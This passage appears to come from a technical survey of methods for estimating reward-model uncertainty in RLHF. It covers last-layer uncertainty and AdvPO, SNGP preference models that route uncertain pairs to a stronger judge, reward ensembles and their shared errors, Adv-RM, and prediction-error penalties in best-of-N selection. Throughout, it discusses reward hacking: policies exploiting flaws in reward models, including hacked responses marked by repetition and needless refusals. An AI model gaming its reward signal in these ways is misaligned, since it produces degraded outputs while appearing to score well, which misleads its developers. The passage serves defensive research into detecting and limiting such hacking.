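When the mean isn't zero, the two can differ greatly, because *M* doesn't subtract it. If the two features again have variances 1 and 4 but the mean is (10, 0), a response at (0, 0) is 10 standard deviations from the mean. Its *U* is still zero, because its reward is zero for any weights, so errors in the weights can't affect it. *U* estimates how wrong the reward could be because of the last layer, so it can be low even when the response is unfamiliar.

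It may also underestimate that error. Suppose a pair of responses has features (5, 1) and (5, −1). The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on their difference, (0, 2), so the pair provides no information about the first weight. But the pair adds 50 to *M* in the first direction and only 2 in the second, so the formula implies that the first weight is better known. A feature that encodes the prompt's topic would behave like the first feature here. The derivation in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* starts from differences between the two responses, which avoids the problem at that step.

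### A penalty on the policy as a whole

The simplest use of *U* is to subtract it from the reward of each response. Zhang and colleagues consider this too cautious and propose AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimization. AdvPO looks for the weights in the ellipsoid that are worst for the policy's average response, relative to a set of reference responses. With *g* as the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses, the objective becomes (leaving out the KL penalty):

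$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

Two responses that depart from the references in opposite directions cancel out in *g*, so this penalty is never larger than the average of the penalties on individual responses. Features that depend only on the prompt also cancel when both averages cover the same prompts, which reduces the problem with *M*. AdvPO can show a developer that the policy has moved in a poorly known direction, but it doesn't identify which responses have.

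Zhang and colleagues first tested whether *U* rises with reward errors. They used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, but randomly altered 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. On both dialogue and summarization, *U* rose with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, while disagreement among three smaller reward models did not rise steadily with the gap on summarization. The comparison uses responses from successive stages of training, during which *U* and the gap both tend to grow, so part of the correlation may reflect only how far training had progressed. The correlation also doesn't establish that *U* identifies which rewards within a batch are wrong.

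As an alternative to *U*, they fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points, to 2,000 examples using the same features. On summaries, its uncertainty, unlike *U*, rose steeply between steps 100 and 500 of training, although the proxy and gold rewards were still close together. The responses had apparently moved away from the training data before the reward model became wrong about them.

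Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with reward models based on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The figures are the percentages of wins and losses for the first policy named:

| Comparison | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| *U* subtracted from each reward, against no penalty | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
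| AdvPO, against no uncertainty penalty | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO, against no uncertainty penalty but with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The first dialogue result amounts to 67 wins and 54 losses, a difference that could easily arise by chance. On summaries, AdvPO's margin falls from 57 points to 16 when the other policy also uses reference responses, so much of the improvement seems to come from the references. Zhang and colleagues note that the reference summaries were of high quality and the reference dialogues were of mixed quality.

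These results seem to conflict with those for InfoRM on whether an ordinary reward model's features are good enough, but the two methods used features for different tasks. Miao and colleagues wanted outliers that correspond to individual hacked responses, whereas the uncertainty in AdvPO only had to rise as the rewards became less reliable. Ordinary features may well be good enough to track reliability but not to identify individual hacked responses.

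### Choosing the reference responses

InfoRM measures distance from the SFT model's responses, while *U* measures distance from the preference data. The choice matters whenever the two sets of responses differ. Suppose the preference pairs about cooking contain only plain paragraphs, but the SFT model often answers cooking questions in bulleted lists. The reward model has then never learned to score such lists. Measuring distance from the preference data could reveal this gap, but measuring from the SFT responses would miss it because the lists are close to those responses.

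Conversely, a high MOP can be a false alarm about the reward model. If the preference data contain many detailed recipes but the SFT model rarely writes them, a policy that learns to write them moves away from the SFT responses and toward responses like those the reward model was trained on. The high MOP would then correctly show that the policy had changed, but not that the reward model was out of distribution.

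The theoretical argument for IBL assumes that the preference data consist of SFT responses, but Miao and colleagues' experiments didn't meet this assumption. They fine-tuned their SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and trained their reward models on Anthropic's preference data, whose responses came from a different language model. The SFT responses may therefore have been somewhat out of distribution for InfoRM from the start. The distance still separated the responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked, perhaps because repetition and needless refusals are unusual in both the SFT responses and the preference data.

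To find where the reward model lacks training examples, a developer would naturally measure distance from the preference data. Distance from the SFT responses can serve as an early warning that the policy is changing. Computing both distances takes little compute once the features are available. A response that is far from the SFT responses but close to the preference data is probably less worrying than one that is far from both.

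The prompts in the reference set also matter. If all the references concern cooking and the monitor receives prompts about tax law, a large distance could come from the prompt, the response or both. Including SFT responses to the new prompts in the reference set would help isolate the effect of the response, but it would hide any shift in the prompts, as measuring rewards against reference responses does.

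## Uncertainty from a model that compares two responses

A pairwise preference model compares two responses and outputs a logit, which the logistic function turns into the probability that people prefer the first response. Because the model never scores a response alone, it doesn't have the problem of an undefined reward level.

A model that compares two responses is an ordinary binary classifier. It takes a prompt and two responses in a given order, and predicts whether the first or the second won. Adding a constant to its logit changes the loss. For example, adding 1 to a logit of 2 raises the predicted probability that the first response won from 88% to 95%. With enough data, the best logit for each kind of pair in the dataset is the log-odds that people prefer the first response. But the data don't determine the logit for pairs unlike any in the dataset, and an uncertainty estimate should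 reflect this.

Predicting the difference directly also avoids counting uncertainty that the two rewards share, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *RewardUQ* finds the largest plausible difference between two separate rewards by subtracting the lower bound of one from the upper bound of the other. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 0.5, each give or take 1. The difference could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5, so the ranking looks doubtful. But if all the uncertainty is about how much the prompt raises or lowers both rewards, they move together and the difference is always 1.5.

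A preference model has a problem of its own, which is that swapping the two responses gives a different input, and nothing in the network forces the two logits to be opposites. Xu and colleagues therefore train on both orders, with the label flipped for the second. When testing, they run each pair in both orders, take half the difference between the two logits, and average the two uncertainties. (The loss printed in the paper scores the swapped copy in its original order, which would undo the swap. This is presumably a misprint.)

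### Distance from the boundary and distance from the data

A classifier's usual confidence depends on how far an input's features are from the boundary between the classes, so it can be high even when the input is far from all the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) for images and chatbot requests. SNGP adds a measure of distance from the training data.

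Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a theoretical reason for doing so. (This is a different Liu from the one behind the energy score.) Suppose nothing is known about the right answers for unfamiliar inputs, and the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case. The best prediction for two classes is then a mixture:

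$$P = q\,p + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here *p* is the classifier's probability and *q* is the chance that the input comes from the training distribution. If *p* is 90% and *q* is 50%, the best prediction is 70%. Assuming the worst case is pessimistic, since a reward model trained on cooking questions can probably judge answers about wine better than chance. But the formula shows why a cautious prediction requires an estimate of how familiar the input is, as well as a logit.

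### How SNGP computes the uncertainty

SNGP changes two parts of the network. The first change, spectral normalization, is meant to stop the hidden layers from mapping very different inputs to the same features. Modern networks consist largely of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the correction can change at most α times as fast as the input, two inputs that are 1 apart leave the block between 1 − α and 1 + α apart, so they can't end up in the same place when α is below 1. To limit α, the training procedure estimates the most that a weight matrix can stretch any vector (its spectral norm) and scales the matrix down whenever this exceeds a chosen limit.

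Xu and colleagues normalize a linear layer in the last block only, with a limit of 1. This limit makes the lower bound on the distance zero, so the theory doesn't rule out a collapse even in that block, and the earlier blocks have no limit. The method relies mostly on the features the language model already has, much like the last-layer uncertainty *U* of Zhang, Ton and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 types and then tested it on requests of no known type. The ordinary model detected these with an AUROC of 89.7%. Changing only the output layer raised this to 94.1%, and adding spectral normalization raised it to 96.9%, slightly more than an ensemble of ordinary models (96.4%). The method helped less when the unfamiliar inputs were similar to the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on pictures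 from CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 79.5% to 79.8%.

The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to its training examples. Let *h* be the hidden features of a prompt with two responses. The new layer computes *D* random features and a logit *g*:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad g = \phi(h)^\top \beta$$

The numbers in *W* and *b* are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts β and the rest of the network. The cosines are useful because the product of two sets of random features approximates a similarity that depends only on distance:

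$$\phi(h)^\top \phi(h') \approx e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Xu and colleagues use 4,096 random features, which is also the number of hidden features in the model.

After two passes over the data for training, they freeze the weights and make a third pass to compute a covariance matrix Σ:

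$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, *p_i* is the predicted probability for pair *i*, and τ is 0.001. The matrix is used like *M* in the last-layer uncertainty *U*, but it weights each pair by how strongly it constrains β. A pair with a probability of 50% has a weight of 0.25, while a pair at 90% has a weight of only 0.09, because the loss hardly changes with β once the model is confident.

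The uncertainty *u* and the final logit are then:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}, \qquad \text{logit} = \frac{g}{u}$$

Xu and colleagues set λ to 10. To get a sense of the scale, suppose some number of training pairs have the same features as a new pair, the model gives each of them 50%, and all other training pairs have a similarity of zero.

| Matching training pairs | Variance φᵀΣφ | *u* |
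|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.98 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.18 |

In this simplified case, *u* = 1.35 corresponds to about 49 matching pairs, or 135 if the model gives each of them 90%.

Suppose a new pair has *g* = 1.2 and *u* = 1.5. Without the correction, the model would give the first response a 0.77 probability of being preferred. Dividing *g* by *u* lowers the logit to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. Because *u* is above a threshold of 1.35, the pair also goes to a stronger judge.

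Since *u* is always positive, dividing by it moves the probability toward 50% without changing which response is ahead. Xu and colleagues interpret *g* as reflecting aleatoric uncertainty and *u* as reflecting epistemic uncertainty. A pair with *g* = 0.1 and *u* = 1.2 has a probability of 52%, but it stays with the preference model because it is familiar. A pair with *g* = 3 and *u* = 1.5 has a probability of 88% and goes to the judge. A rule based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would send the first pair to the judge before the second.

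The choice of λ affects the probability more than the ranking. Liu and colleagues normally use π/8, about 0.39, which makes the corrected probability approximately the average probability over all plausible logits. With that value, the example would have *u* = 1.02 and a probability of 0.76. Raising λ to 10 doesn't change the order of pairs by *u*, but it makes the probability deliberately cautious rather than an average.

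### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues trained the preference model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons. With SNGP, the model was slightly less accurate than the same model with an ordinary output layer. It got 87.3% of pairs right on RewardBench, compared with 87.7%, and 68.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.7%.

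The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which declared one response better or called a tie. At each threshold, Xu and colleagues compared the result with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives accuracy after routing:

| Threshold for *u* | RewardBench: pairs sent | Chosen by *u* | Chosen at random | RM-Bench: pairs sent | Chosen by *u* | Chosen at random |
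|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by *u* is better in every row where there is a choice. On RewardBench, sending 9.2% of the pairs to the judge gives about 40% of the improvement the judge can provide.

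The gain from routing is the share of pairs sent to the judge, multiplied by the judge's lead over the preference model on those pairs. Sending 44.1% of RM-Bench raised accuracy by 13.9 points, so the judge's lead was roughly 32 points on the uncertain pairs, compared with about 11 on the rest. Both leads are approximate because the benchmark's average weights four categories equally. Routing by uncertainty therefore sends the judge the pairs where it helps most, but the judge would also have corrected many of the remaining pairs, including some where style favors the wrong response. On RM-Bench's hard part, accuracy after routing was 65.3%, almost 14 points below the judge's accuracy when it scores every pair.

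The gain also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy in each category. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% in math and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, can work through a problem before choosing an answer, and it scores 95.7% in math and 87.8% in code by itself. In chat, where it has less of an advantage, accuracy rose only from 67.1% to 73.2%. The same preference model would gain less with a weaker judge, even if *u* identified unfamiliar pairs perfectly.

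Safety is the RewardBench category where the uncertainty doesn't help. When 42.5% of all pairs were sent to the judge, accuracy on safety pairs was 91.6% with random choice and 90.0% with choice by *u*. The random result was probably lucky, because it is higher than the 91.1% that the judge gets on all the safety pairs. The preference model starts at 89.4%, so sending 42.5% of these pairs at random should give about 90.1% on average, and choosing by *u* did no better.

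Counting judge calls slightly overstates the method's advantage, because uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. On RewardBench, with 24.1% of pairs sent to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds when the pairs were chosen by *u* and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Even so, the method reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random choice needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

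### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar pairs

A slide summary by Xu and colleagues gives the correlation between *u* and accuracy as −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. The paper emphasizes how unlikely such correlations are to arise by chance, but with thousands of pairs even a weak correlation is statistically certain. If these are rank correlations across individual pairs, as the paper's description suggests, they can be converted into an AUROC for detecting errors. With *e* as the share of pairs the model gets wrong:

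$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{|\rho|}{\sqrt{12\,e\,(1-e)}}$$

This gives about 68% for RewardBench and 64% for RM-Bench. That helps in deciding where to use a limited number of judge calls, but many errors still fall below any reasonable threshold.

There is less evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xu and colleagues call HelpSteer2-Preference in-distribution and the two benchmarks out-of-distribution, and report that average uncertainty is higher on the benchmarks. They give no AUROC for distinguishing the datasets. They also don't report how many HelpSteer2 pairs exceed each threshold, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A threshold of 1.40 classifies at least 90% of RewardBench as familiar, although they call every pair in it out-of-distribution.

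A different benchmark is also not necessarily harder. The preference model was more uncertain on RewardBench than on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, but its accuracy was higher (87.3% versus 79.3%), probably because many RewardBench pairs have a clear winner. Comparing uncertainty across datasets would therefore give the wrong idea about the model's errors here, although uncertainty is a weak but correct signal of errors when comparing pairs within a dataset.

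In principle *u* can reach 100, but no pair in either benchmark exceeded 10, and few exceeded 1.45. The benchmarks may resemble the training data, or the network may map unfamiliar pairs to features near those of familiar ones, the collapse that spectral normalization is supposed to prevent. A test on translated or scrambled pairs, like the one LeVine and colleagues ran for the energy score, would help distinguish these explanations.

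### Training a policy with the router

For reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues use RLOO, one of the methods that need only reward differences. It samples *K* responses to each prompt and compares each response with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p(x, y_i, y_j)$$

Here *p* is the final logit, and training makes responses with a positive *A* more likely. If *u* is above the threshold for a pair, the judge's verdict replaces its logit with 2 for a win, −2 for a loss or 0 for a tie. A response with logits of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 against three others has *A* = 0.57. If the last pair is uncertain and the judge prefers the other response, *A* becomes (0.8 + 0.4 − 2)/3 = −0.27. A single verdict can therefore reverse the direction of training for a response, even when the judge is wrong.

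Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on 19,456 prompts with four responses each. They measured the result on Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. These are the win rates:

| Share of pairs sent | Chosen by *u* | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

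The starting model won 24.5%, so the preference model alone accounts for most of the improvement. The differences between routing methods are small compared with the confidence intervals of about ±2 points. Random routing with a few judge calls also did worse than no judge calls, which is hard to explain except as noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rates ranged only from 25.1% to 26.5% across all the trained policies, and on MT-Bench a policy trained with random routing tied for the best score. The results favor choosing by *u*, but they don't establish that it produces better policies.

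These runs also provide little evidence about reward hacking. The policies trained for only one pass over the prompts, with a KL penalty, and the runs had no stronger reward for detecting when the preference model began to be wrong. At a threshold of 1.35, only 6.6% of the policy's pairs counted as uncertain, compared with 24.1% on RewardBench. By this measure, the policy's responses stayed more familiar to the preference model than the benchmark's did.

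Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of compute in larger groups. For *K* responses, a preference model has to compare *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, with two passes per pair to cover both orders, while a scalar reward model needs only *K* passes.

| Responses per prompt | Scalar model: passes | Pairs | Preference model: passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
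| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

The number of judge calls grows in the same way if the share of uncertain pairs stays constant. With 256 prompts per batch, four responses each and 9% of pairs sent to the judge, a batch requires about 138 calls, which take less than a minute at the 200 requests a minute that Xu and colleagues had available. With 16 responses, it requires about 2,760 calls, which take 14 minutes. A tournament reduces the number of comparisons. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that Kimi K3, a recent language model, uses one to rank candidates. A knockout tournament among 16 responses needs only 15 comparisons, but it finds a winner without estimating all the differences that RLOO averages.

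### Other ways to choose the pairs

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of this experiment with a different preference model or judge. Xu and colleagues also tested *u* only against random choice. They did not test it against sending the judge the pairs whose logits from an ordinary preference model are closest to zero, so it is hard to know how much SNGP contributes.

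*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a similar rule for language model judges. When a quarter of the cases could be checked, choosing them by the gap between scores captured 5% of the best possible gain. Prompting the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and choosing cases by the interval's width captured 26%. The paper attributes the gap's poor result to mixing up uncertainty with prompt difficulty. This supports Xu and colleagues' decision to separate *u* from *g*, though a judge's written scores may behave differently from a preference model's logits.

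*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also accepts confident verdicts and passes uncertain ones on, but it measures confidence with the MSP, the probability a judge gives to its chosen label. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites evidence that such probabilities are overconfident and that judges are sensitive to the order of the options. *SCOPE* addresses this order sensitivity by asking the judge about each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. The number of calls reported by Xu and colleagues implies that DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair in only one order, so any preference for the first or second position would carry over into training.

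*SCOPE* also lets the user choose a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts, such as 10%, and sets the threshold to meet it. Xu and colleagues' thresholds don't correspond to an error rate, so a developer would have to find suitable values by trial. However, such guarantees normally assume that new pairs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and distribution shift breaks that assumption.

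Better starting weights may matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* found that model size and initialization affected its models most, and that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modeling. Xu and colleagues started from a general-purpose chat model instead. *RewardUQ* tested models that score each response separately, so it is only a plausible guess that the same holds for models that compare two responses.

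A single network also can't show whether another network trained on the same data would have given a different result. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but notes that it misses this kind of epistemic uncertainty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that as one training setting increased, a policy's responses moved closer to the center of the training data in the reward model's hidden features, yet an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them more.

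## Disagreement between models and prediction error

Several reward models trained on the same preference data form an ensemble. Comparing their rewards shows how much a reward depends on chance. The models should agree when the data show which response is better, but otherwise their rewards differ because each model generalizes differently.

Another signal requires only one reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's hidden features on typical responses, and a large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual.

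### The spread of rewards

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) made this approach popular for classifiers in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Their method remains strong, and did almost as well as SNGP on the chatbot requests.

A reward model outputs a number instead of class probabilities, so the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation. For *K* reward models, where *r_k* is the reward from model *k*:

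$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

A developer can flag responses with a high *u*, or subtract a multiple of *u* from the average reward so that the policy avoids responses on which the reward models disagree.

The models in an ensemble have to differ, and training several full copies takes a lot of compute. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, needed about 32 GPU-hours to train one reward model with 8 billion parameters, so an ensemble of five would take about 160. Methods that need less compute put many small output networks on top of one frozen language model, train several small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters), or switch off random parts of a single network at each pass (dropout).

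A small ensemble also estimates the spread poorly. Suppose the rewards that different training runs would give a response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With three models, *u* falls between 0.23 and 1.73 in 90% of cases. With 20 models, the range is 0.73 to 1.26. A threshold on the spread of three models will therefore flag many responses by chance.

### False disagreement from offsets

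The training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, so each member of an ensemble can learn a different level. These differences increase the standard deviation used to measure disagreement, even when all the models rank the responses the same way.

Three made-up reward models show the effect. The last column gives *u* after centering, which means subtracting each model's average reward for the prompt.

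| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | *u* | *u* after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, answer A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking, answer B | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tax law, answer A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax law, answer B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the cooking question, all three models score answer A 2 points higher than answer B, so they agree completely on the preference. On the tax question, model 1 scores A higher, model 2 scores B higher, and model 3 scores them equally. Yet without centering, the cooking answers look twice as uncertain as the tax answers.

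Offsets can also hide real disagreement. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the real disagreement is unrelated to them and has a standard deviation of 1, the variances add, so the real disagreement raises *u* only from 2 to 2.24.

With two responses, centering turns each model's rewards into plus and minus half its reward difference. So *u* is half the standard deviation of these differences across models, and it measures their disagreement about the preference.

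*RewardUQ* describes centering as a crucial step that developers often overlook. Its ensembles are trained with a penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two rewards in each preference pair, which pulls that sum toward zero. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the rewards may not be centered on an unfamiliar prompt. Bukharin and colleagues instead rescale each model's rewards to have an overall mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. This removes an offset that is the same for all prompts. But if a model is 2 points too high on cooking and 2 points too low on tax law, the errors cancel out in its overall mean, and the false disagreement remains. Sampling several responses to the new prompt and subtracting each model's average reward for them removes both kinds of offset.

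### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give the main evidence for and against reward ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data gave very different rewards to responses from a policy trained against one of them. The policy could raise its reward from one model without raising its reward from another trained on the same data. Disagreement between reward models is therefore a reasonable sign that the preference data do not determine the reward for a response.

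Ensembles reduced reward hacking in these experiments but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes all the members made similar errors. Pretraining each member separately worked better than changing only the random seed for fine-tuning.

The reason is visible in the formula for *u*. Each model's reward consists of the true quality, an error *b* that all the models share, and an error *e_k* of its own:

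$$r_k = r^{*} + b + e_k$$

The first two terms are the same for every model, so they cancel in *u*, which measures only the spread of *e_k*. Suppose a bulleted answer deserves a reward of 1, and three models that learned to overrate bullet points give it 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The average is 3 points too high, but *u* is only 0.1. Adding more models would make the estimate of the spread more precise but would not correct the 3-point error. Ensembles of small output networks on one frozen language model are probably the most vulnerable to shared errors, because their members all rely on the same features.

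Disagreement may also carry little information about ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a much larger "gold" reward model. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the SFT model and −0.70 on responses from a policy that had learned to cause disagreement. They conclude that subtracting the disagreement from every reward during training may mostly add noise.

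An uncertain response can be good or bad, so a near-zero correlation between uncertainty and quality doesn't rule out a correlation between uncertainty and the size of the reward model's error. The experiment didn't report that second correlation. The figure of −0.70 comes from responses produced by a search for disagreement, so hacked responses from an ordinary training run may not show such a clear pattern.

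### Turning disagreement into training data

Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement to find new training examples for a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to look for responses that one reward model overrates and another does not. It keeps a response if two conditions hold:

- The reward is above the average for the SFT model's responses to the same prompt.
- The disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT responses. If disagreement on SFT responses followed a normal distribution, about 2.5% of them would exceed this limit.

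Each of these responses becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair, with an SFT response of above-average reward as the preferred half. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

No person labels the new pairs, so the method depends on the assumption that a response with a high reward and high disagreement is worse than an ordinary one. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with three leading public reward models. The table shows how often a judge preferred the response that the reward model had ranked lower:

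| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judgments of about 50 pairs per method mostly support the assumption. For the largest model, however, about a fifth of the automatic labels would be wrong or doubtful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the responses may also have misled the language models acting as judges, which could explain the 24%. The assumption could also fail if a policy really improved but the reward models disagreed about its new responses.

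Responses that exploited one reward model exploited others weakly or not at all, which is encouraging for ensembles of models with different origins. But a search for disagreement is bound to find errors that at least one other model doesn't share, so the result is little evidence of how common shared errors are.

The new training data made reward models more resistant to hacking. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test, the method did at least as well as averaging an ensemble's rewards or subtracting the ensemble's disagreement from the reward, but it only slightly raised the best quality a policy reached. Accuracy on RewardBench barely rose, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

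Using many more than 1,000 new pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the pairs are too similar. The method also takes about three times the compute of the usual procedure, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses responses that all the reward models overrate. The search failed after two rounds, which means the remaining errors no longer produce disagreement it can find. Some of them may be errors that all the models share.

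### Predicting the reward model's features

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) developed random network distillation to make game-playing agents explore. A network with fixed random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict this list in situations the agent has already seen. It predicts badly in new situations, so giving the agent a bonus for large errors encourages it to explore.

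Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn the bonus into a penalty and use it in best-of-N selection. They also replace the random network with the early layers of the reward model. The method has five steps:

1. Sample typical responses from the policy. Yu and colleagues used up to 5,000 examples based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.
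2. Run each prompt and response through the first 10 layers of the frozen reward model and record the hidden features, *T*.
3. Train a separate network, *P*, with 10 simpler layers, to predict these features from the same text. This needs no human labels.
4. For each new response, compute the squared prediction error, α.
5. Rescale the reward and the error to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, combine them, and choose the response with the highest result.

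The paper gives the combination as:

$$\alpha(x,y) = \|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2, \qquad r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

In the experiments, however, λ = 1 means using the error alone, which implies a weighted average in which the reward has a weight of 1 − λ. With the main setting of λ = 0.8, the error would then count four times as much as the reward. Suppose that, after rescaling, one response has a reward of 2 and an error of 1.5, and another has a reward of 0.5 and an error of −0.5. Their combined scores are −0.8 and 0.5, so the method picks the response with the lower reward.

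Like the Mahalanobis distance, the prediction error depends on hidden features and a set of familiar examples. But it doesn't assume that the features follow a single Gaussian distribution, so it can handle several clusters of familiar responses. Running the two 10-layer networks takes roughly as much compute as running the reward model, and the reward model has already computed *T*.

The method works only if *P* is a limited predictor, because a network that could predict the features of any text would have no error on unfamiliar responses either. When Yu and colleagues gave *P* the same architecture as the reward model's layers, the error on familiar text fell by about half, but the final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler versions. A developer therefore can't choose the best predictor by its training error alone.

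### Results with up to 512 responses

Yu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing from up to 512 responses. The reward model was a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, like the one in the energy score experiment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best *N* and at *N* = 512:

| Test problems | Reward alone: best | Reward alone: 512 | Error alone: best | Error alone: 512 | Both: best | Both: 512 |
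|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, choosing responses by reward alone lowers accuracy by almost 8 points as *N* grows, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. Using the prediction error as well prevents most of this loss. Accuracy still falls by 1.5 points from its peak in the table, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with *N*. Their "15.5% boost" is a relative figure that compares the method's best result at any *N* with the reward model's result at *N* = 512. When both use 512 responses, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

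The predictor had seen only GSM8K problems, so the other two rows test it on unfamiliar prompts. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning problems of many kinds. On both, the error alone does better than the combination. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model picks a correct answer only 1.7% of the time at *N* = 512, so using it makes selection worse, and any method that ignores it will look good by comparison. The result still suggests that the error can rank responses to the same unfamiliar prompt, probably because an unfamiliar prompt raises the error for all of them.

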